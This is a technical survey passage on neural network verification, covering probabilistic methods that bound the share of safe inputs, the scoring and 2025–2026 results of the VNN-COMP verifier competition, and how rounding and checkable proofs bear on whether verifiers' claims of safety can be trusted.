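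Because exact counts soon become impractical, the paper also proposes a randomised method, CountingProVe. If the exact count times out, CountingProVe samples some violations and cuts the region at their median, leaving about half of the violations on each side. It keeps one side at random and tries the exact count again, repeating these steps until the count finishes. Multiplying that count by 2ˢ, where s is the number of cuts, gives an estimate for the whole input set.

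This estimate is right on average, because the method reaches each final region with probability 1/2ˢ and multiplies its count by 2ˢ. A single estimate can still be far too high. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds the true count by a factor of 2^β or more with probability at most 1/2^β, so CountingProVe divides it by 2^β. It repeats the procedure t times and keeps the smallest result. That result is too high only if all t results are, which happens with probability at most 1/2^(βt), or 1 in 1,024 for β = 1 and t = 10.

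CountingProVe gives a lower bound on the violation rate that holds with high probability, but a safety claim needs an upper bound. ε-ProVe, a 2024 tool by some of the same researchers, provides one by enumerating safe regions, again with a statistical guarantee. Sampling can support such a guarantee without bound propagation. If at least 1% of a region were unsafe, the chance that 688 random inputs from it would all be safe would be less than 0.1%. So if all 688 are safe, the user can claim with 99.9% confidence that less than 1% of the region is unsafe. The region may still contain violations, so "safe" has a weaker meaning here than in the bracket.

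### Keeping the safe part of a region

When a linear bound proves only part of a region safe, *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) keeps that part and measures its volume, whereas *Clip-and-Verify* discards it.

On the whole interval of the example, the linear bound is −0.05 everywhere, so it proves nothing. After a cut at 0, each half has an exact linear formula:

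- On [−1, 0], m(x) = x + 0.95, which is positive above −0.95.
- On [0, 1], m(x) = 0.95 − x, which is positive below 0.95.

Three checks therefore certify exactly 95% of the inputs, whereas 39 checks with interval arithmetic certify just under 93%.

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that produce them. Computing it exactly takes time exponential in the number of neurons, so Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska compute a part of it that is certain to be safe. If the property consists of several linear inequalities, each one yields a linear bound on the inputs, and the inputs that satisfy all of these bounds form a polytope. The method produces a list of such polytopes that don't overlap. It is anytime because the inputs in every polytope already on the list have been proved safe.

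For each region, the method estimates how much of the safe volume the polytope misses. It then splits the region whose polytope misses the most, either by input or by ReLU. It stops when the estimated total volume reaches a target or after a fixed number of rounds. The method also tunes the slopes of the ReLU relaxation to enlarge the polytope, whereas other verifiers choose slopes that raise the lowest value of the bound. It samples points in the region and adjusts the slopes so that more of them fall inside the polytope.

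All these volumes are estimated from random samples, because computing exact polytope volumes at every step takes too long. A bad estimate may lead to a poor split, but it can't make a polytope unsafe. However, proving a claim such as "at least 90% of the inputs are safe" requires a guaranteed volume. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska give a separate procedure for such claims and prove it sound and complete.

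A safe part of the preimage gives only an upper bound on the violation probability. *PREMAP* (2024) adds a lower bound by using linear upper bounds on the margin. Every input where such a bound is negative is a violation, so the remaining inputs form an outer approximation of the preimage. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) computes both inner and outer approximations in the same way.

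### Branch and bound on probabilities

In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) work only with boxes, whose probabilities are easy to compute exactly. If the inputs are independent, for example, the probability of a box is the product of each input's probability of falling within its range. Their tool, PV, also handles Bayesian networks, which describe how variables such as age and income depend on each other.

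In each round, PV takes a batch of the most probable open boxes, since settling those would narrow the bracket most. It computes both bounds on the margin for each box, adds the safe boxes to the certified share, subtracts the unsafe ones from the upper limit, and halves the rest. To choose which input dimension to cut, PV uses interval arithmetic to estimate which cut would improve the bounds most. Boetius and colleagues prove that the bracket converges if PV regularly cuts the longest side instead. The interval arithmetic rule, their fastest, doesn't meet this condition, but a mixture of the two rules does and is about as fast.

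PV stops once its lower and upper bounds are tight enough to prove or disprove the claim. For example, a common fairness rule requires the approval rate for a disadvantaged group to be at least 80% of the rate for an advantaged group. If PV has shown that the first rate is between 41% and 44% and the second is between 46% and 50%, the ratio is at least 41/50, or 82%, so the rule is satisfied and PV can stop. On an earlier benchmark of fairness claims, PV took a median of 4 seconds and the older tool FairSquare took 44, counting only the claims that both tools settled.

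To assess safety, Boetius and colleagues measured how often three ACAS Xu networks violate one of the properties from Katz and colleagues when inputs are uniformly distributed. ProVe_SLR is an exact counting tool from Marzari's group.

| Network | PV, 10 s | PV, 1 min | PV, 1 h | Exact rate and time, ProVe_SLR | Upper bound at 99.9% confidence and time, ε-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43%, 8 h 46 min | 3.61%, 65 s |
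| 4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15%, 12 h 21 min | 0.73%, 20 s |
| 5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20%, 4 h 35 min | 4.52%, 57 s |

PV ran on an old desktop without a graphics processor, and the times for ProVe_SLR come from a more powerful machine. After an hour, the three brackets no longer overlap, so a user could rank the networks by violation rate without an exact count.

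The comparison with ε-ProVe is closer. On two of the networks, PV's upper limit after 10 seconds was lower than ε-ProVe's after about a minute, and PV's limit holds with certainty. On network 4,9, ε-ProVe reached a limit of 0.73% in 20 seconds, while PV's was still 1.55% after a minute. In a larger comparison, PV found a tighter limit in less time in 13 of 36 cases.

PV slows down sharply as inputs are added. Boetius and colleagues tested this with networks that predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. All the variables are discrete, so a user could also try every combination.

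| Input variables | Possible inputs | Faster method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Trying every input |
| 4 | 38,000 | PV |
| 8 | 2.4 billion | Neither finished within an hour |

With seven variables, PV took less than 30 minutes. Network size hardly affected the time, even with 10,000 neurons, but the larger networks were no better at the task and may have learned equally simple rules.

### Splitting on neurons

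Image classifiers have far too many inputs for this approach, so *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on neurons. For each ReLU case, the verifier bounds the probability that a random input belongs to the case and satisfies the property. Adding these bounds over all cases gives lower and upper bounds on the probability that a random input satisfies the property.

In the example with −0.05, the linear bounds on the whole interval show only that between 0% and 97.5% of the inputs are safe. BaB-prob then splits on the second neuron. The active case contains the inputs from 0 to 1. Those below 0.95 are safe, and they make up 47.5% of all inputs. The inactive case contributes another 47.5%, so exactly 95% of the inputs are safe.

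BaB-prob always splits the case with the widest bracket, and it has two rules for choosing which neuron to split on. The ordered rule picks an undecided neuron from the earliest possible layer. When no undecided neurons remain in the layers before it, the neuron's input is an exact linear function, so the split itself adds no error. The other rule uses the score from Bunel and colleagues to rank neurons by how much a split should raise the lower bound on the margin. It skips neurons whose sign the linear bounds can't determine for more than 1% of inputs.

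The user sets a threshold, which was 95% in the experiments. BaB-prob stops as soon as the bracket lies entirely above or below the threshold, so the final bracket may be wide. For example, with a 95% threshold, it stops at a bracket of 96% to 100% without narrowing it further.

Wang and Tsiotras tested inputs with random Gaussian noise and allowed 120 seconds per query. The table shows the share of queries that each method settled. PROVEN, a method from 2019, computes one set of linear bounds and never splits.

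| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob, ordered | BaB-prob, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| linearizenn | 4 | 20.0% | 100% | 95.0% | 81.7% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10.2% | 92.5% | 48.4% | 47.9% |
| Control tasks | 2–5 | 0% | 91.7% | 100% | 100% |
| SafeNLP | 30 | 35.3% | 41.5% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Digits, 6 hidden layers of 256 | 784 | 23.3% | 23.3% | 100% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 3,072 | 3.3% | 0% | 13.3% | 33.3% |

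PV is better on two of the three benchmarks with up to five inputs, and BaB-prob is far better on the rest. On the digit network, the ordered rule took 6 seconds on average, while PV took 92. The score-based rule does better on convolutional networks, where the early layers have so many neurons that working through them in order takes too long.

BaB-prob is sound if it computes the probability of each case exactly, but this takes too long with many inputs. In their experiments, Wang and Tsiotras estimated each probability from 100,000 random samples. They calculated that more than 99.5% of the verdicts have a confidence above 99.99%, but estimates from samples don't guarantee that a verdict is correct.

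This weakens the case for using BaB-prob, because a user can get the same kind of guarantee by running the network on random inputs. With 100,000 inputs and a true safe share near 95%, the estimate would be within about 0.3 percentage points at a similar confidence, whatever the network's size. Wang and Tsiotras used a sampling tool to find the right answers for their smallest test networks. BaB-prob would have a clear advantage only if it could compute the probabilities of its cases exactly.

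Proof is more useful when violations are very rare. If none of n random inputs violates the property, the user can conclude with 99.9% confidence that the violation probability is below about 6.9/n. Showing that it is below one in a billion would take almost seven billion samples. A sound bracket does not require these samples, because a single check can prove that a large region contains no violations. It also includes a list of regions, so a control system could look up whether its current input lies in a safe one.

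### Boxes that follow the safety boundary

Halving a box places the cut without regard to the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. If that boundary lies close to one side, most of the box may be safe, but separating the safe part can take many cuts. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses random samples to place the cuts. The paper defines a probabilistic hull as a box whose probability is easy to compute under the Gaussian distribution of the inputs.

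Their tool takes the most probable open box and runs the network on random inputs from it. If some are safe and others unsafe, it draws more samples and keeps mainly those with outputs near the boundary between safe and unsafe. It then fits a regression tree, which cuts the box along one input dimension at a time so that the outputs within each part are as similar as possible. CROWN checks each resulting box. The samples only suggest where to cut, so a misleading sample can't make the bracket wrong.

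The published algorithm stops when the open boxes have a total probability below ε, which guarantees a bracket narrower than ε. The experiments use a weaker rule and stop when no single open box has a probability above ε, so many small boxes can add up to a wide bracket. On ACAS Xu network 2-2, where ε was 0.00001, the final bracket was 6.75 percentage points wide, so at least 6,750 boxes were still open.

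The main comparison is with ProbStar, a 2023 tool that traces the input set through the network and works only with ReLU. The rocket lander network controls the landing of a simulated Falcon 9 first stage and has nine inputs. The table gives the width of the final bracket in percentage points.

| Network and property | Hulls, width | Hulls, time | ProbStar, width | ProbStar, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
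| ACAS Xu 1-6 | 1.5 | 47 s | 6.3 | 316 s |
| ACAS Xu 3-7 | 7.6 | 386 s | 8.6 | 465 s |
| Rocket lander 0, right tilt | 65.2 | 34 s | 71.5 | 141 s |
| Rocket lander 1, left tilt | 7.9 | 13 s | 35.7 | 117 s |

The hull method was faster and had the narrower bracket on all nine ACAS Xu networks, but ProbStar was better at proving inputs unsafe and had the tighter upper limit on the safe share for eight of them. Running both tools and keeping the tighter lower and upper limits narrows the safe share for network 1-6 to between 98.5% and 99.7%. The hull method was at its best on this network, partly because Li, Chen and colleagues chose their settings by trying 250 combinations on it.

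They also compared the method with plain branch and bound on nine versions of the ACAS Xu networks that use the smooth activation function tanh. Within 30 minutes, plain branch and bound met the stopping rule on only two, where the hull method was 17 and 21 times as fast. The speedup over PV may be smaller, because the plain version always split the longest side, and Boetius and colleagues had found that choosing the dimension by estimated improvement works better in practice.

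### What a share means

A certified share depends on the assumed distribution of the inputs. In the example with −0.05, 5% of the inputs are unsafe if x is uniform on [−1, 1], but 50% are unsafe if x is uniform on [0.9, 1]. The proved regions are still valid because the network and the property are the same, but their probabilities change. The 31 checks that bounded the unsafe share between 1.56% and 7.81% for the first distribution bound it only between 0% and 93.75% for the second, because nearly all of [0.9, 1] is still undecided.

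The choice of distribution is often a guess. The ACAS Xu results assume that every combination of distance, angle and speed in the box is equally likely, but there is no reason to expect this of real air traffic. A violation rate of 0.15% therefore doesn't mean that one real encounter in 670 violates the property.

The certified share matters even less when an attacker chooses the inputs. An attacker who can set x to any value in [−1, 1] will set it to 1, and the property will fail every time. For images, a gradient-based attack can find violations that random noise would almost never produce. A certified share is useful against random disturbances such as sensor noise, but protection from an attacker requires the original yes-or-no proof.

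The number of inputs limits how narrow a bracket can get. Open boxes collect along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. Halving the sides of these boxes roughly halves their total probability, but with d inputs, covering the boundary then takes about 2^(d−1) times as many boxes. The number of open boxes stays about the same with one input, as in the first table of this section, but grows about 16-fold with five inputs and 256-fold with nine.

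PV's results on ACAS Xu roughly match this estimate. An hour is 360 times as long as 10 seconds, so with five inputs the bracket should become about 4.4 times narrower, the fourth root of 360. The measured brackets became 4.4, 5.4 and 16 times narrower. At the slowest of these rates, narrowing the bracket for network 4,3 from 0.63 to 0.063 percentage points would take about another 10,000 hours.

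Dividing the input space into boxes is impractical for images with 784 pixels. A verifier can instead split on neurons and estimate each case's share of the inputs by sampling, but the resulting upper and lower bounds are no longer proven.

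## Time limits in competitions, and whether the answers can be trusted (up to 2026)

Most researchers compare verifiers by how many queries each settles within a time limit, and few by certified share. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has counted settled queries in this way every year since 2020. Its rules determine how long a verifier may run, how an unfinished run is scored, and which wrong answers are likely to be noticed.

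### Limits, machines and points

A VNN-COMP benchmark is a set of related queries, and whoever proposes it chooses the time limit for each query. Under the rules set out by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the limits within one benchmark may add up to at most six hours. The time per query therefore depends largely on how many queries there are. ACAS Xu has 186 queries with 116 seconds each, which comes to almost exactly six hours, although the original runs took anywhere from seconds to days. SafeNLP has 1,080 queries with 20 seconds each. (Two benchmarks exceeded the cap in 2026, with totals of 11.5 and 15 hours.)

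The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Teams can choose either 64 virtual processor cores without a graphics processor or fewer cores with one. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools used 32 cores and a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. The organisers also measure how long each tool takes to start, which ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds, and adjust its time limits to compensate.

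| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct proof | 10 |
| Valid counterexample | 10 |
| Wrong answer | −150 |
| Timeout, crash or "unknown" | 0 |

The organisers scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and a negative total counts as zero. Since 2025 they have given no bonus for speed. On one ACAS Xu query in 2026, the verifiers PyRAT and ACT both earned ten points, although PyRAT took 2.1 seconds and ACT took 99.3. ACT would have exceeded the time limit and earned no points if it had taken half a minute longer.

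A nearly finished proof earns no more points than a crash while loading the network, so teams have no reason to report partial results. Stopping a hopeless run early doesn't change the score either.

However, a guess gains points on average if it is more than 93.75% likely to be right, because its expected score is 10p − 150(1 − p), where p is the probability that it is right.

### The 2025 and 2026 results

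*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered the 2025 competition and one withdrew during the evaluation. The competition had 16 regular benchmarks, each with votes from at least half the participants, and 9 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won, followed by NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox.

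In July 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools. The regular track had grown to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 queries (93.8%). The table shows the top four tools and SuperSimple, which came ninth.

| Tool | Score | Proved safe | Counterexamples | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
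| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal baseline that runs a gradient-based attack, then two kinds of bound propagation, and never splits. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, and it ran without a graphics processor. Branch and bound seems to matter mainly for safe queries. The experiments on search order and lookahead also suggested this for queries that had already been attacked.

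The penalties decided third place. NeuralSAT solved 963 SafeNLP queries, but 86 penalised answers reduced its score on that benchmark to zero. If it had returned "unknown" for those 86, it would have scored 89.2 there and finished just ahead of PyRAT.

Most of the queries that α,β-CROWN failed to solve come from five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Limit per query | Queries | Not solved by α,β-CROWN |
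|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 100 s | 200 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 s | 200 | 40 |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 30 s | 180 | 28 |
| TinyImageNet | 100 s | 200 | 23 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 360 s on average | 60 | 22 |
| The other 19 | various | 2,533 | 19 |

The verifier solved 13 of the 24 benchmarks completely, including ACAS Xu, so its unsolved queries are all in the other 11. The published results don't separate timeouts from crashes, but most of the unsolved queries are probably timeouts. Their concentration in a few benchmarks is partly deliberate. For the vision transformers and CIFAR-100, the proposers removed every query that a single round of bound propagation could prove, and the CORA team chose a short time limit to encourage fast verification.

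A query may also go unsolved because of how the network is written rather than what it computes. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites existing networks so that more neurons can change state. Each rewritten network computes the same function as the original but is harder to verify.

### How to read a plot of solved queries against time

Competition reports and research papers usually show running times in a cactus plot. The plot sorts each tool's solved queries from fastest to slowest, with the number of queries on the horizontal axis and the time per query on the vertical axis. If the curve passes through 150 queries at 10 seconds, the tool solved 150 queries in at most 10 seconds each. A curve that extends further to the right means more solved queries, and a lower curve means faster ones. Some papers swap the axes or plot cumulative time instead.

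A plot of queries solved against time leaves out unfinished runs. Suppose two tools solve the same 40 of 50 queries in the same times. Their curves are identical even if, on the other ten, one tool has certified 99% of the inputs and the other has certified none. The plot also doesn't show which queries each tool solved, so two tools with similar curves may complement each other well or not at all.

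The curve at 10 seconds shows how a tool would do under a 10-second limit only if the tool would behave the same way under that limit as under the longer one used in the run. VNN-COMP passes the limit to the tool when the run starts, so a tool can, for example, spend longer on an attack when the limit is longer.

### How much a limit can change

Challenging Certified Training shows how strongly a result can depend on the limit. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, started with six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Of these 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, or 5%. He then chose 60 queries by running time:

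| Time in the preliminary run | Queries chosen |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 s | 12 |
| 10 to 100 s | 12 |
| 100 to 1,000 s | 18 |
| Timeout | 18 |

On these 60 queries, the success rate would have been 20% with a limit of 10 seconds, 40% with 100 seconds, and 70% with 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, or 63%. The same verifier on the same networks has a timeout rate of either 5% or 30% at 1,000 seconds, depending on who picks the queries, so a success rate is hard to interpret without both the time limit and the rule for selecting queries.

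The timeouts can also obscure which network is more robust. Two of the six networks classify CIFAR-10 images with pixel changes of up to 2/255. The narrower one is correct and proven robust on 66.04% of test images, and 6.58% of its queries timed out, so its true figure lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. The wider one is correct and proven robust on 60.28%, and 14.33% of its queries timed out, so its true figure lies between 60.28% and 74.61%. Because these ranges overlap, a longer limit could reverse the networks' ranking.

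### When one more pixel multiplies the work

The time a query needs can also grow abruptly when the property becomes slightly stronger. L0-TRE, the 2018 tool that counted changed pixels, got as far as pairs of pixels in a 28 × 28 image. There are 307,000 such pairs but 2.4 trillion sets of five, because each pixel added to these sets multiplies their number by more than a hundred.

The verifier in *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) computes a linear lower bound on the margin, in which each pixel can lower the result by at most a certain amount. The worst set of pixels is therefore the one with the largest amounts, so the verifier doesn't have to go through the sets one by one.

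Suppose the bound is 1.0 at the original image and the largest possible reductions are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. With two changed pixels, the margin is at least 0.1, so a single check covers all 307,000 pairs. With three, the bound is −0.2 and the check is inconclusive. (In practice, the linear bound also gets looser as more pixels may change.) FocusBranch can then split the query by fixing one of the changed pixels. If that pixel can lower the bound by only 0.05, the worst case is 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.05, and that part is verified. FocusBranch fixes another pixel only in the parts where the fixed pixel can lower the bound by 0.1 or more. If the bound is still inconclusive once all the changed pixels are fixed, a mixed-integer solver settles the case.

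The tool can also treat many cases together. A part may require, for example, that at least two of the changed pixels come from the group {1, 3, 7, 8}. Every pair from this group appears in {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} or {3, 7, 8}, so three smaller parts, one for each of these groups, replace the original. Before the search, FocusBranch samples parts of different kinds, estimates how many it could close and how long each would take, and picks the plan with the shortest predicted time.

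With up to five changed pixels, it verified 87.2% of the candidate queries on fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average, and 85.9% on convolutional networks, in 151 seconds. The strongest earlier tool verified 42.5% and 61.4%, respectively.

A FocusBranch run that times out may already have proved a weaker result. When FocusBranch fixes one pixel in a five-pixel query, it checks all images with at most four changes elsewhere, which include every image with four or fewer changes in total. Verifying one such part therefore proves that changing any four pixels cannot change the label. But the published algorithm returns only "Verified" or a counterexample, so a user whose run times out never learns this.

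Deng and colleagues prove that a "Verified" answer is correct if the mixed-integer solver is sound. These solvers normally calculate with rounded numbers, so that condition may not hold exactly.

### Who checks a claim of safety

The VNN-COMP organisers check counterexamples by running the network on them, but they have no comparable test for reports of safety. If two tools give conflicting answers, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. Otherwise, the organisers accept the other tool's answer. A tool therefore loses points for a false report of safety only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

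SobolBox benefits from this. It samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and calls a query safe if it finds no violation of the property. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound, but 204 of them received full points in 2026. On a benchmark of image generators, it got credit for nine safe verdicts, one more than any other tool, and received two penalties.

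On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT, which builds on the search methods of ABONN, Oliva and BMiner, received credit for proving all 200 queries safe, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. This may be a real advance, but the proposers warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers, because they removed nearly all queries with a known counterexample. On a benchmark of distorted digits, where six other tools solved all 72 queries, the organisers penalised seven of ACT's answers, all on unsafe queries. The results don't show whether ACT called these queries safe or returned invalid counterexamples.

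A tool can be penalized even when its verdict is right. Agate, an early prototype, received 955 penalties. Its developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that writes them out, so many of its verdicts may have been right.

Two benchmarks test soundness directly. SoundnessBench hides counterexamples where gradient-based attacks rarely find them. In 2025 every query had a counterexample, so any claim of safety indicated a bug. α,β-CROWN's only regular-track penalty of 2026 came on this benchmark, where NeuralSAT received eight. SAT ReLU encodes 100 logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, so the right answers are known in advance. The organisers don't yet use known answers like these for scoring, but Ladner and colleagues list this as a plan.

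### How rounding breaks a proof

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, whereas computers store numbers with a fixed number of digits. The common 32-bit format has about seven decimal digits. Above 16,777,216, or 2²⁴, it can represent only every second whole number. Consider the margin

m(x) = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216, for x in [0.5, 1].

In real arithmetic m(x) = x, so the margin is at least 0.5 and the property holds. In 32-bit arithmetic, x + 16,777,216 rounds to 16,777,216 for every x in the interval, so the margin is exactly 0 and the property fails at every input. The proof is correct, but for a different function from the one the computer runs. Networks rarely contain such large numbers, but smaller rounding errors occur throughout an ordinary network.

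The order of operations also affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 gives 16,777,216, but 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) gives 16,777,218. A GPU may add the same terms in a different order from a CPU, so the same network can return slightly different outputs on two machines.

Rounding also affects the verifier's own bounds. If the true lower bound is −0.0000001 and the computed one is 0.0000001, the verifier closes a region that it should have split. Branch and bound is especially prone to this error because it stops splitting as soon as the bound is positive, so some regions close with bounds barely above zero. A verifier can prevent this error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness when it runs on a CPU. They entered it on a machine without a GPU in 2025 but chose one with a GPU in 2026,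 so the claim may not cover all of its 2026 results. A simpler precaution is to close regions only when the bound exceeds a small threshold, such as 0.001. This requires more splits, and it is safe only if the threshold is larger than the accumulated rounding error.

The competition changed its counterexample test in 2026 because of rounding. Earlier editions accepted inputs that violated the constraints by a small amount. Two contradictory answers could then both be correct, because a query can be safe as stated but unsafe once the constraints are relaxed. Now the input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of the standard software. If the output misses the unsafe set by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets ten points, but its counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof.

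Suppose the smallest margin is 0.00003. One tool proves the property, and another returns the input with that margin as a counterexample. Both tools get full points, although only the proof is right. Ladner and colleagues describe this scoring rule as a compromise and note that the reference output is itself a rounded calculation.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also make its claim of safety checkable by recording a proof. Marabou's proofs rely on Farkas' lemma, which states that a system of linear inequalities Ax ≤ b has no solution exactly when there are multipliers y ≥ 0 with yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0. Multiplying the inequalities by these numbers and adding them up gives an obvious contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −0.3. Finding the multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

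The opening example, m(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + 0.3 on [−1, 1], needs two cases because only the second neuron can change state. A counterexample would need m(x) ≤ 0.

| Second neuron | A counterexample needs | Limit on the input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | x + 1.3 ≤ 0 | −x − 1 ≤ 0 | 0.3 ≤ 0 |
| Active | 1.3 − x ≤ 0 | x − 1 ≤ 0 | 0.3 ≤ 0 |

The certificate for each case is the pair of multipliers (1, 1). In a deep network, a case may also rely on bounds for many neurons, and the proof has to justify each bound, so the proof files can become large.

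A checker can use exact fractions, so rounding errors in the verifier can no longer produce a false proof. The multipliers don't have to be exact. If rounding turns the second multiplier in the inactive case into 0.999, the sum becomes 0.001x + 0.301 ≤ 0, which is still impossible because x is at least −1, so the left side is at least 0.3. If the multipliers are too far off, the checker rejects the proof, and the user gets no result rather than a wrong one.

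The closed regions of an unfinished run can be checked in the same way. If the run stops after the inactive case, the top row of the table is still a complete proof that no counterexample makes the second neuron inactive. To check it, the checker needs only the neuron states that define the case, the multipliers, and any limits the case relies on. If the claim is about the whole input set, the checker must also confirm that the cases cover that set. Marabou outputs a proof only with an UNSAT verdict, so getting partial proofs from it still requires dividing the input set beforehand.

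α,β-CROWN could offer something similar. Its lower bound is valid for every permitted choice of α and β, so these numbers can act as a certificate. If the verifier saved them for each closed region, a separate program could recompute the bound in one pass with careful rounding, without repeating the optimisation. The price would be memory, since a run can close tens of thousands of regions.

VNN-COMP doesn't require proofs of safety, though Ladner and colleagues name them as a longer-term goal. The 2026 results add a reason to want them, because an AI programming assistant, Claude Code, largely built Vibecheck, the verifier that came second with no penalties, over two months. With a checkable proof, a user has to trust only the checker, which can be far shorter than the verifier.

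A certificate of this kind still applies only to the network in real arithmetic. The example with 16,777,216 has a valid certificate, although the property fails on the actual machine. To cover that machine, the proof must allow for the network's own rounding. In the example, rounding can change the sum by up to 1 and the margin is never above 1, so a verifier that made this allowance would correctly fail to prove the property.
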